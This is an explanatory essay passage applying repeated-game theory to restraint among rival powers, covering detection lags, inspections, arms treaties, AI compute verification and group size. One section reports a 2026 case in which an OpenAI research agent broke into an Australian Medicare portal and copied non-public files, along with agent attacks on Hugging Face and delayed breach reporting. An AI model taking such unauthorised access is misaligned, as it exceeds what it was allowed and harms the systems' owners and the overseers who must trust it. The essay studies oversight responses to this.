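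Passing the test does not guarantee restraint. The 1% and 2% alarm rates pass it at 0.1% a year, yet the shared punishment fails at those rates. Sugaya and Wolitzky did prove a near-converse, under which sufficiently patient players can reach almost any payoffs better than a one-round equilibrium. It requires the following:

- All players see the same signals, with a separate and independent signal about each player's conduct.
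- Detectability is large relative to 1 − δ for every way of disobeying the plan.
- No signal is extremely rare relative to 1 − δ.
- The feasible improvements are varied enough that the plan can reward one player without rewarding all of them equally.

Sugaya and Wolitzky calculated how large the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ must be in a prisoner's dilemma where full cooperation is worth 1 and the players move very often. For both players to average 0.9, the ratio must be at least 2, and about 340 is enough. The two results don't settle whether a ratio between those figures is enough.

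### When acting faster does not help

With perfect monitoring, responding ten times sooner raised the highest tolerable discount rate tenfold, but this need not hold when signals are noisy. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) separates three changes that are equivalent when monitoring is perfect: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and a shorter lag before players receive accumulated information. With imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate always makes more cooperation possible, but the other two changes always make less cooperation possible when the interest rate is already low.

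Making decisions more often doesn't make up for poor monitoring, partly because it doesn't make information arrive any faster. If the powers decide every month instead of every year, each decision period brings only about a twelfth of a year's evidence. In the example with a yearly detectability of 0.010, the monthly figure is about 0.0008. A power that discounts at 5% a year needs about 0.0042 a month, so detectability is still too low by a factor of five.

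Frequent reports can also do harm. The shared alarm described earlier goes off in 1% of years under compliance and 2% if one power violates. With yearly reports, each power must lose 200 points after an alarm to deter a violation that gains 2. Each power then loses an average of 2 points a year to false alarms, which is the whole benefit of restraint. If the powers instead get a report only every second year, and punish only when both years raised an alarm, they punish by mistake once in 10,000 two-year periods. A single violation doubles that chance. The punishment must now be 20,000 points, but each power loses an average of only 2 points every two years to false alarms, or 1 point a year, which leaves half the benefit of restraint.

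The arrangement works only if the powers stay ignorant in the meantime. A power that learned of a clean first year could violate in the second without risk. A power must also be extraordinarily patient, with a discount rate of about 0.005% a year, to have 20,000 points to lose. This fits the finding by Abreu and colleagues that delay helps when interest rates are low.

How evidence arrives also matters. Sannikov and Skrzypacz distinguished information that accumulates gradually from information that comes in sudden, revealing events. Colluding chemical firms, for example, can follow futures prices almost continuously, though each movement carries very little information, and they occasionally see where a large client places an order. Both kinds of information can be used to punish a suspect through transfers to its rival. But when the only available punishment hurts both sides, gradual information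 becomes useless as decisions become very frequent.

When evidence arrives gradually, shortening the period makes false alarms more frequent. Cutting the period to a hundredth of its length cuts the gain from violating for one period to a hundredth. But a test sensitive enough to deter the violation still raises false alarms about a tenth as often per period. Since a year now contains a hundred times as many periods, mistaken punishments become about ten times as frequent. When evidence comes from sudden events, their yearly frequency stays about the same. In earlier work, Sannikov and Skrzypacz found that two firms cannot collude if they move frequently, sell identical goods and watch a single fluctuating price.

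Once the evidence is clear, a quick response is still valuable, because further delay only prolongs the violator's gain.

### When each side has its own evidence

Rival powers often rely on their own intelligence services, so one may see an alarm that the other does not. They may then disagree about whether a violation occurred. If A retaliates for something that B did not do, B sees an unprovoked violation and has reason to retaliate.

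A deeper problem arises when the two powers' errors are independent, so that for any given conduct A's signal carries no information about B's signal. Suppose that both are following a plan of restraint without randomising, and A receives an alarm. A knows that B had no reason to violate, so it concludes that the alarm is false. It also has no reason to think that B saw anything unusual, so it expects B to keep holding back. If restraint was A's best choice before the alarm, it still is. A therefore ignores the alarm, and B, knowing this, can violate freely. Green and Porter's firms avoid this problem because they all see the same low price and expect one another to act on it.

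One solution is to make each power exactly indifferent between punishing and ignoring an alarm, so that it is willing to act on its private signal. Another is to let the powers communicate. *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (McLean, Obara and Postlewaite, 2024) studies players who act, receive private signals and then make public announcements in every round. In an earlier approach by Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, a player's announcement did not affect its own future payoff, so it had nothing to gain or lose by lying. Their method also used third parties' signals to work out which of two players had committed a violation, and these signals are unavailable when there are only two powers.

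McLean and colleagues required every violation, and every lie that would change later play, to lower the player's payoff by at least some fixed amount. They found conditions on the combined pattern of announcements under which a folk theorem still holds.

Exact indifference is fragile because it depends on the discount factor. Suppose that a power gains 2 points now by violating and loses a fixed amount next year. It is indifferent if the loss is about 2.10 points at a discount rate of 5%, or about 2.02 at 1%, so a penalty that makes the 5% power indifferent would give the 1% power a strict reason to comply. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) asked which equilibria remain if a strategy must be optimal for every sufficiently high discount factor at once. This is a natural requirement when nobody knows how long the relationship will last. It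 also suits a country whose citizens differ in patience, because all who are patient enough can agree that the strategy is right.

With perfect monitoring, little changes. Grim trigger passes in the running example because it works for every δ of at least 0.5, and a folk theorem still holds with a slightly different minmax. With noisy public signals and no public lottery, players can generally randomise only when their actions form a one-round equilibrium. This rules out some useful plans. In one example from Cavounidis and colleagues, players who occasionally defect on purpose can achieve more cooperation overall, because the signal then reveals a further defection much more clearly.

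The strictest result concerns private signals whose errors are independent. In a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is then the one-round equilibrium repeated for ever, so the two powers would take every year, however patient they were. The result does not cover powers that announce what they have seen or whose sensors tend to make the same mistakes.

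## How soon can rivals see and answer a violation?

Even conclusive evidence can come too late. If B is certain to discover that A has been taking resources, and certain to retaliate, A still keeps what it gained in the meantime. The response lag includes the time B needs to notice the violation, satisfy itself and its allies that the evidence is sound, decide what to do, and carry out a response that affects A.

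### The longest delay that still deters

With the lag fixed at one year or ten, the grim-trigger threshold gave the highest discount rate at which restraint pays. Turning it round gives the longest lag that still deters a power with a known discount rate. With a lag of L years, δ is e^(−rL), so restraint pays when e^(−rL) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). Taking logarithms gives

**L ≤ ln[(T − P)/(T − R)]/r.**

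The next table applies this to the three temptations used earlier, with R and P still at 3 and 1.

| T | Longest lag at 5% a year | Longest lag at 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 years | 693 years |
| 21 | 2.1 years | 105 years |
| 201 | 73 days | 10 years |

If a power's discount rate, r, is one-fiftieth as high, mutual restraint can survive a delay fifty times as long between a violation and the response. When the temptation to violate is large, the longest such delay is about (R − P)/(T − R) divided by r, so doubling the violator's extra yearly gain, T − R, halves the time its rival has to respond.

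The 693-year limit applies only if nothing else cuts the future short. If a disaster also has a 1% chance each year of ending the relationship, the effective rate is 1.1% and the limit falls to 63 years.

### Distance

Powers spread across several star systems would face a delay that no intelligence service could shorten. Light from a violation D light-years away takes D years to reach the other power, and even an immediate response takes at least D more years to arrive, so the total delay is at least 2D years.

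In the running example, two powers that discount at 5% a year could deter each other across about 7 light-years, enough to reach Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, at 4.2 light-years. With T = 21, the range shrinks to about one light-year, which is too short to reach it. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, the two ranges are about 347 and 53 light-years. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so deterrence from one edge to the other would require a discount rate below about 0.00035% a year.

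These are best cases, because only a message travels at the speed of light. If B has to send ships at a tenth of that speed, the news takes D years and the ships take 10D. The 0.1% power's range then falls from 347 light-years to 63. Inside the solar system, travel causes much more of the delay than the signal does. Light takes about four hours to get from Earth to Neptune, but the Voyager 2 probe took twelve years.

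B could halve the delay by retaliating against something A owns nearby as soon as the news arrives, provided that whoever did the taking cares about A's property back home. B could also station guards next to A's outposts with standing orders to respond. They might act within days, but B would learn of their mistakes only D years later, and over several centuries the guards' goals might come to differ from B's.

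### Treaties with and without inspectors

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, did much to shorten the time each would need to see and answer a violation by the other. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged detailed data on their forces twice a year and notified each other when weapons moved or changed status. Each could also make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Together they carried out 328 inspections and sent more than 25,000 notifications.

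Up to ten of each side's yearly inspections went to bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. Suppose a government had secretly overloaded one missile in ten, and each of ten inspections a year checked one missile at random. The inspectors would need about a year on average to find an overloaded missile, with a 35% chance of finding none in the first year and a 12% chance of finding none in two. According to the formula, a one-year lag is short enough to deter a 5% power when T is 21 but far too long when T is 201.

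Both sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 but promised to stay within the treaty's limits. The United States then stopped sending its own data and notifications. In its report to Congress on 2024, the US State Department said it could not determine whether Russia had stayed under the warhead limit all year, and that Russia may have exceeded it slightly for part of the year. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for one more year, but Donald Trump called for a new treaty instead. In November 2026 the two men met Xi Jinping, the first time all three leaders had met together. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), they agreed only to keep discussing how to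 reduce nuclear risks.

Inspections are useful even when they end, because a power that turns inspectors away shows its rival at once that something has changed. The rival can then prepare, even if it cannot tell what the other power is now doing.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, so it gave no warning when the Soviet Union violated it. When the treaty came into force in March 1975, with the Soviet Union among its main sponsors, Moscow was already expanding a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation the following year, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Western scientists disagreed about whether to believe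 them. The first senior insider to describe the programme, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in October 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, and in 1994 a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson showed that the Sverdlovsk victims had been downwind of the plant on a single day.

Western governments therefore waited over 14 years for an inside witness and about 17 for an admission. With the running example's payoffs, a 17-year lag makes cheating profitable for any power that discounts at more than about 4.1% a year. The real lag was longer still, because discovery led to little punishment. After debriefing Pasechnik, London and Washington raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, since they wanted his cooperation on other things. The United States had also renounced biological weapons in 1969, so it could hardly threaten to return to them. The strategist Fred Iklé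 had already argued in *After Detection—What?* (1961) that a potential violator fears detection only if it expects the other side to respond.

### What inspectors give away

Inspections shorten the lag, but few agreements have good ones. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is because inspectors can learn too much. An inspector who can confirm that a country has no hidden missiles may also learn where its permitted missiles are, how well it defends them and how few of them work. A rival could use this information to plan an attack or demand concessions. An arms agreement is therefore possible only if some level of inspection would catch cheating without making the inspected side unsafe. For many weapons no such level exists, so states keep arming even though both sides would prefer a deal.

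In the 1990s, United Nations inspectors were checking whether Saddam Hussein had destroyed Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. American intelligence used the inspection mission to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Saddam also wanted Iran to believe that he might still have such weapons. He therefore had reason to obstruct the inspectors even though he had no stockpiles left to hide, as the countries that invaded Iraq in 2003 discovered.

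The lag formula can include this cost. Suppose that being inspected costs each power c points a year in lost security for as long as the agreement lasts, whether or not it complies. The longest tolerable lag becomes

**L ≤ ln[(T − P − c)/(T − R)]/r.**

If inspections reduce the benefit of restraint by 1 point and the discount rate is 5%, the longest lag the agreement can survive falls from 14 years to about 8. Inspections that shorten the lag from 20 years to 5 would therefore be worthwhile, but shortening it only to 10 would not save the agreement. If inspections reduce the benefit by 2 points, none would be left, even with an instant response.

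One way to reduce c is to let inspectors confirm one fact without learning others. Physicists have designed tests that would show whether an object is a genuine warhead without revealing how it works. Random checks of a few sites disclose less than a full survey. Weapons that can survive an attack also reduce c, because a government with missiles on submarines at sea loses little when a rival learns how many it has.

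### What outsiders can check about AI

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) extended the argument in *Dual Use Deception*. They expect agreements to be hardest when a technology looks the same in military and civilian use and is widespread in both. Inspectors then have to look almost everywhere, and they see much that is unrelated to the agreement. AI fits this description closely enough to worry anyone who wants a treaty on it. For example, the chips that run a customer-service chatbot can also train a system for planning cyberattacks.

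The largest data centres are easy to find. One with hundreds of thousands of chips needs as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph its cooling equipment and substations during construction. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, so governments could in principle register each chip at the factory and track it from there.

Chips that have left the factory are harder to follow. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. American export law had banned these sales, yet outside analysts could not estimate their number to within a factor of ten. Knowing where a chip is also does not reveal who is using it, because customers can rent computing power from another country.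 The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent.

The hardest thing to establish is what the chips are computing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) concluded that states could eventually check compliance with rules for AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips in six largely independent ways. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower protections. A monitoring device might record the data passing between chips. A secure facility that both sides trust would then repeat a random sample of the declared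 work and report only whether the results matched. This would reduce the exposure that Coe and Vaynman describe, because the inspectors would never see the model itself. But Baker and colleagues warned that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices.

Even with all six methods working, smaller projects could escape detection. Better training methods keep reducing the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation required had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a result that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 160 in four years. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute therefore proposed a treaty in 2025 that would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That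 many chips fit in two servers, which no satellite could find, so a rival would have to depend on sales records and informants, much as Western governments depended on Pasechnik.

A finished model is even harder to control, because anyone who has the file can copy it without leaving a trace at any data centre. Large construction projects give rivals years of warning, but training methods, small clusters and copied models may give none.

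### Not knowing what one's own agents did

In Green and Porter's cartel model, each firm knows its own output, but a power that delegates work to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, may not know what its own agents have done.

In June 2026 OpenAI set an internal AI agent to research public spending on medicines. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and copied non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes documents later tabled in the Australian parliament, which give most of the dates below.

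| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

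OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing its models' past behaviour. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the company began the review after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Australian government systems had missed the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why.

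The harm was small. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. A three-month lag would also be harmless in the running example, because at 5% a year it would make a deliberate violation worthwhile only if T were above about 178.

The model cannot account for a violation that nobody chose. The threat of punishment works on a power that weighs the costs before it acts, but OpenAI's managers had no such decision to make. The threat can still lead a power to supervise its agents more closely. It can also do harm if the power sincerely denies what its agents did, because its rival may think it is lying and retaliate.

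Supervision can improve quickly. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its models in real time during testing, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in unexpected ways. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports his claim that this allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another case of improper access within 48 hours. That figure comes from the company and doesn't cover intrusions that failed to set off the alarm.

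A company that knows of a breach may also delay reporting it. OpenAI waited 29 days after recording the breach before it wrote to anyone in Australia. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that reporting was at their own discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Albanese's government plans to make reporting compulsory with a law it will introduce in 2027. The parliamentary committee went further and recommended placing independent experts inside the leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). These experts would not have to wait for the company to decide what to disclose.

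### The US–China incident channel

After a summit between Trump and Xi in Washington, the United States and China announced on 25 and 26 September 2026 that they would create a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence". The two governments also announced a regular dialogue on AI risks, with the next exchange due by November.

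By late November the two countries seem to have agreed on the channel but not yet opened it. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they were still establishing it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ noted that he did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would start.

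A warning channel could help with the problem of sincere denials. If A's agent breaks into one of B's systems and A reports it before B finds out, B has some reason to treat the breach as an accident. Deliberate violators could also claim accidents, so the powers could agree that whoever reports an accident must return what it gained, which would remove the benefit of a false report.

Much of what a US-China AI incident channel would need is not yet in place. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Triolo thinks an AI agent entering websites in either country without authorisation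 would be likely to trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would qualify under Triolo's criterion but not under Chan's.

Triolo's first condition probably matters most for the lag. A hotline can carry a warning in minutes, but only after someone has a warning to send. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese and the hotline already open, OpenAI would still have taken 83 days to tell anyone outside the company, unless American law had forced it to report sooner. Even such a law would have made no difference for about the first 54 days, because OpenAI had nothing to report.

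## How does the number of powers matter?

Powers other than these two could gain the means to reach the resources beyond Earth, and an agreement on AI might need a dozen signatories. With n powers, each still complies under grim trigger if δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), where T is now its payoff from violating alone. The effect of an extra power depends on how it changes these three payoffs, so restraint doesn't necessarily get harder as the number of powers grows.

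### A prize to share or a good to pay for

Suppose that n powers divide a yearly harvest worth 1, so that each gets 1/n. A violator can take the whole harvest for one year, after which they fight over it and nobody gets anything. Complying is worth (1/n)/(1 − δ) and violating is worth 1, so restraint holds if

**δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.**

The minimum discount factor that sustains restraint is 0.5 for two powers, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. For a power that discounts the future at 5% a year, the longest response lag that still deters defection is 14 years with two powers, 4.5 with five and 2.1 with ten. Cartels that sell identical goods face the same problem, because a member that slightly undercuts the agreed price wins every customer until the others respond.

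Other agreements ask each power to pay for something that benefits everyone. Let each contribute 1 unit a year, and suppose that the contributions are worth m times their cost in total, divided equally. If all contribute, each gains m − 1. A power that keeps its unit while the others pay gets m(n − 1)/n, and if nobody pays, each gets 0. The threshold is then

**δ ≥ (n − m)/[m(n − 1)],**

which rises with n but never passes 1/m.

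Now suppose instead that each contribution is worth a fixed amount a to every power, however many there are. A government that keeps a dangerous pathogen out of its laboratories, for example, may protect each of the others equally whether there are three or thirty. A violator saves 1 − a, whatever the number of powers. What it stands to lose grows with every partner, so the threshold falls:

**δ ≥ (1 − a)/[a(n − 1)].**

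The table compares these cases, with m at 1.5 and a at 0.4.

| Powers | Shared harvest | Public good, fixed total return | Public good, fixed return to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | not worth paying for |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.02 |

Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, also note that theory implies no general link between group size and the patience required. They point to standard oligopoly models in which larger groups need less patience. Resources beyond Earth look more like the harvest, because each extra power shrinks everyone's share without shrinking what a violator could grab.

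### Weak links, false alarms and bystanders

The formulas assume identical powers. Maor (2010) observes in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* that when discount factors differ, grim trigger is an equilibrium only if every player's factor meets the threshold. Whether the agreement holds therefore depends on the least patient power, or on the most tempted one if temptations differ. If each power independently has a 90% chance of being patient enough, the chance that all of them are is 81% for two powers and 35% for ten.

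Unequal shares can sometimes keep a power with a low δ in the agreement. In the harvest example, a power complies as long as its share is at least 1 − δ. Suppose four powers have a δ of 0.9 and a fifth has 0.7. The four need at least 10% each, and the fifth needs 30%. An equal split fails because it gives the fifth power only 20%, but giving it 30% and the others 17.5% each meets every power's minimum.

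False alarms also become more frequent as the number of powers grows. If each power sets one off in 1% of years, two powers have a false alarm in about 2% of years and ten have one in 9.6%. If any alarm leads to ten years of general punishment, two powers would spend 83% of the time on good terms and ten would spend only 51%.

Having more powers also makes it harder to know whom to blame. If there are only two and an innocent one finds that someone has been taking resources, it can conclude that the other did it. Among ten powers, it has nine suspects, and the guilty one can join in accusing the rest.

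A third power can help sustain restraint by confirming or contradicting an accusation, mediating between the parties, or joining in the punishment. Suppose that each of ten powers plays the original game separately with each of the other nine, and that a violation against one partner ends restraint with all of them. The violator gains 2 points once and then loses 18 a year, so the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.1. But a power that expects all nine to retaliate would do better to cheat all nine at once, which would gain it 18 points and return the threshold to 0.5. Collective punishment therefore helps most when chances to cheat come up one at a time.

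### Large groups

Some groups can observe only a noisy total, such as the amount of fish left in a sea. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2018) studies when such signals reveal too little about any one player's actions to deter cheating. It borrows differential privacy from computer science, where researchers devised it to limit what published statistics reveal about one person. In the simplest form of differential privacy, changing one player's action never multiplies the probability of any event by more than a fixed factor, e^ε.

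Pai and colleagues proved that if ε is small enough for a given discount factor, the players do almost the same in every period as in a one-round equilibrium. This is because a violation can then reduce the violator's expected future payoff by a fraction of at most about ε. If yearly payoffs are between 0 and 1, the largest gain that any plan can deter is therefore about εδ/(1 − δ). When ε is 0.001, this limit is 0.02 for a player that discounts at 5% a year. For a player that discounts at 0.1% a year, it is about 1, which is the largest gain possible, so the limit rules out almost nothing.

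The theorem applies more to crowds than to great powers. Suppose the only signal is the percentage of players who took something, measured with an average error of ten percentage points. If the errors follow the distribution usually used in differential privacy, ε is 10/n. With 10,000 players ε is 0.001, but with ten it is 1, and the limit is then well above any possible gain even at 5% a year.

In Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Repeated Games with Many Players* (2021), whether a large group has enough information to sustain cooperation depends on the ratio (1 − δ)N/K, where δ is the discount factor, N is the number of players, and K measures how much the signals can reveal about their conduct. If this ratio is very large, players can do little better than they would by ignoring the future. If the ratio multiplied by log N is small enough, a folk theorem holds even when the group only audits its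 members at random.

When the number of inspections is fixed, adding powers makes each violation less likely to be caught. Suppose inspectors can examine one of n powers each year, chosen at random, and establish for certain what it did that year. If they find a violation, the others hold the guilty power to 1 point a year for ever. With the payoffs used throughout, a violation gains 2 points but carries a 1/n chance of losing 2 points a year afterwards, so restraint requires δ ≥ n/(n + 1). This scheme could work with up to 19 powers if they discount at 5%, and up to 999 if they discount at 0.1%. A second yearly inspection would roughly double both limits.

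Sugaya and Wolitzky's 2026 version of the paper considers games with independent noise in each player's conduct. It measures information by channel capacity, the most that a signal can convey about what the players did. Cooperation is impossible if capacity per member is much smaller than the discount rate, so a group that doubles in size needs about twice the monitoring. This result extends the trade-off in their earlier bound on detectability to whole groups. The requirements are much stricter if the plan must reward or punish all members together, as Green and Porter's price wars do.

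Anonymity can prevent cooperation even among patient players. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) considers games in which some players may always take the same action whatever happens, and nobody knows how many there are. One extra violation therefore looks much like one extra player of that kind. Under fairly mild conditions, cooperation in the anonymous prisoner's dilemma breaks down almost completely. Great powers are not anonymous, although the source of a cyberattack may be unknown.

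### Who can see whom

Powers might also observe only their neighbours and depend on them for news of everyone else. In a chain of four powers, A–B–C–D, A hears about C and D only through B, so B could hide a violation by C or invent one. If A and D could also observe each other, the chain would become a ring, and news could bypass any single liar.

Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain the usual range of bargains on any network that stays connected after the removal of any one player, provided the feasible payoffs are varied enough. Jérôme Renault and Tristan Tomala had earlier shown that this result can fail on other networks. For instance, a network in which everyone communicates through one central power doesn't meet the connectivity condition, however well that power observes the rest.

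Players in Benso's scheme have a motive to lie, since those who punish a supposed violator later receive a reward. Each message therefore carries a random number as an authentication key, which helps players expose a neighbour who passes on a false report. In a ring of ten, the procedure reserves 119 rounds of messages for spreading the violator's name, which might take minutes on Earth but many centuries between stars. It also assumes that only one player breaks the rules at a time. Two colluding powers on either side of a third could cut the third off from honest reports.

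### Experiments with cartels and groups

Economists have studied the effect of numbers mostly in artificial markets, where each participant plays a firm and chooses how much to produce, as in Green and Porter's model. In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) compared markets of two, three, four and five firms. Pairs colluded to some extent, and groups of three produced about as much as in the one-round equilibrium. Groups of four or five never colluded and typically produced at least the equilibrium amount.

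Later work supports the pattern. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined earlier results with two new experiments involving 368 participants, and found that collusion fell from two firms to three and again from three to four. More time did not make the larger groups permanently collusive. Daniel Friedman and colleagues found that small markets which began competitively became more collusive over 1,200 rounds. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth reproduced this with two firms, but not in any of their four-firm markets.

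In these markets, changing the number of firms also changes their incentives. In the standard design, the grim-trigger threshold is 0.53 for two firms and 0.61 for four. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, separated the two effects with 360 participants who played 20 rounds. In standard markets, pairs produced 2% more than the one-round equilibrium and groups of four produced 30% more. They then made each firm's profit depend on its rivals' average output instead of their total, which kept the main payoffs the same for every group size. Average output stayed within about 2% of the equilibrium in groups of two, three and four. Firms in pairs still chose collusive quantities more often (5.8 rounds out of 20, compared with 3.0 in groups of four), but they also chose very competitive quantities more often.

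Hanaki and Masiliūnas cite a similar result for public goods. In 1988 Mark Isaac and James Walker found that people contributed less in groups of ten than in groups of four, but only when each contribution returned less to each member of the larger group. Both experiments suggest that changes in incentives explain much of the decline in cooperation usually attributed to group size.

However, all these games had a known end, so collusion was not an equilibrium for purely self-interested players. Martínez-Martínez and Normann used games that could stop at any moment and lasted a minute on average. Participants could switch between cooperating and defecting at any time. Their payoffs depended on the share of the others who cooperated, so the grim-trigger threshold did not change with group size. Even so, cooperation fell from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. Groups of two and three learned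 to cooperate more over the 21 games, while larger groups did not.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute this to uncertainty about what the others will do. They extend to n players the even-odds test of whether restraint is the better bet. If the payoffs from the original table depend in the same way on the share of others who hold back, the threshold becomes

**δ ≥ 1.5/(1.5 + 0.5^(n − 2)).**

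The minimum discount factor at which restraint is worthwhile is 0.6 for two powers, 0.92 for five and 0.997 for ten. With a one-year lag, the highest discount rate allowed falls from 51% to 8% and then to 0.26%, so ten powers would meet the requirement if they discounted at 0.1% a year but not at 5%. With ten powers, lasting restraint requires all nine of a power's partners to start by holding back. If each has an even chance of doing so, that happens once in 512 times.

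In the experiment, the official discount factor was 0.9983, above the 0.996 that even groups of nine needed to sustain cooperation. But it applied to periods of a tenth of a second, which is faster than people can react. Allowing one second for a reaction lowers the factor to about 0.983, which is too low for groups of nine.

*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) tested the same explanation by varying both group size and the temptation to defect. One defector could spoil the outcome for the whole group. By the last five games, 50.3% of participants in pairs opened with cooperation, compared with 3.5% in groups of four facing the same temptation. Other groups of four stood to gain only $1 by defecting, instead of $9, a reduction that the model predicted would exactly offset the larger group size. After the opening round, cooperation in these groups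 did not differ significantly from cooperation in pairs.

Requiring fewer cooperators did not help. Groups of four in which any two members could secure the joint benefit cooperated less than ordinary pairs, because the four also had to settle who would cooperate and who would free-ride.

Conversation made a much larger difference. In one version of the game, fewer than 1% of participants cooperated in the first round when they could not communicate, but 95% did after free discussion, and the cooperation rate in later rounds was 80%. The benefit vanished when Boczoń and colleagues lowered the chance of another round until cooperation was only barely an equilibrium. Fonseca and Normann's *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (2012) also found that talking raised profits for any number of firms in experiments on price competition. Since powers can negotiate, experiments without communication probably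 overstate how much a few extra members would hurt an agreement, although discussion cannot sustain an agreement when the payoffs make violation worthwhile.

### Broad treaties and deep ones

Governments negotiate environmental treaties, but these often achieve little. The economist Scott Barrett offered an explanation in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). In his model, countries decide whether to join a treaty, and the members then choose the pollution cuts that are best for them as a group. The treaty is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

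In a simple version, each unit of cuts is worth 1 to every country, and a country that cuts q units pays q²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit. In a treaty with k members, each cuts k units, because each counts the benefit to all k members. If one leaves, it goes back to cutting 1 unit, and the others reduce their cuts to k − 1 units each.

With n countries in the world, a member of a three-country treaty gets n + 1.5 whether it stays or leaves, so the treaty just holds. A member of a four-country treaty gets n + 5.5 if it leaves, compared with n + 4 if it stays. A treaty can therefore hold with at most three members, whether the world has five countries or 200. With 100 countries, each gets 99.5 without a treaty and would get 5,000 if all cut by the amount that is best for the world. A three-member treaty gives each member 101.5 and each outsider 105.5. Barrett found that under other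 assumptions about costs and benefits many countries may join, but only where they would gain little from cooperation.

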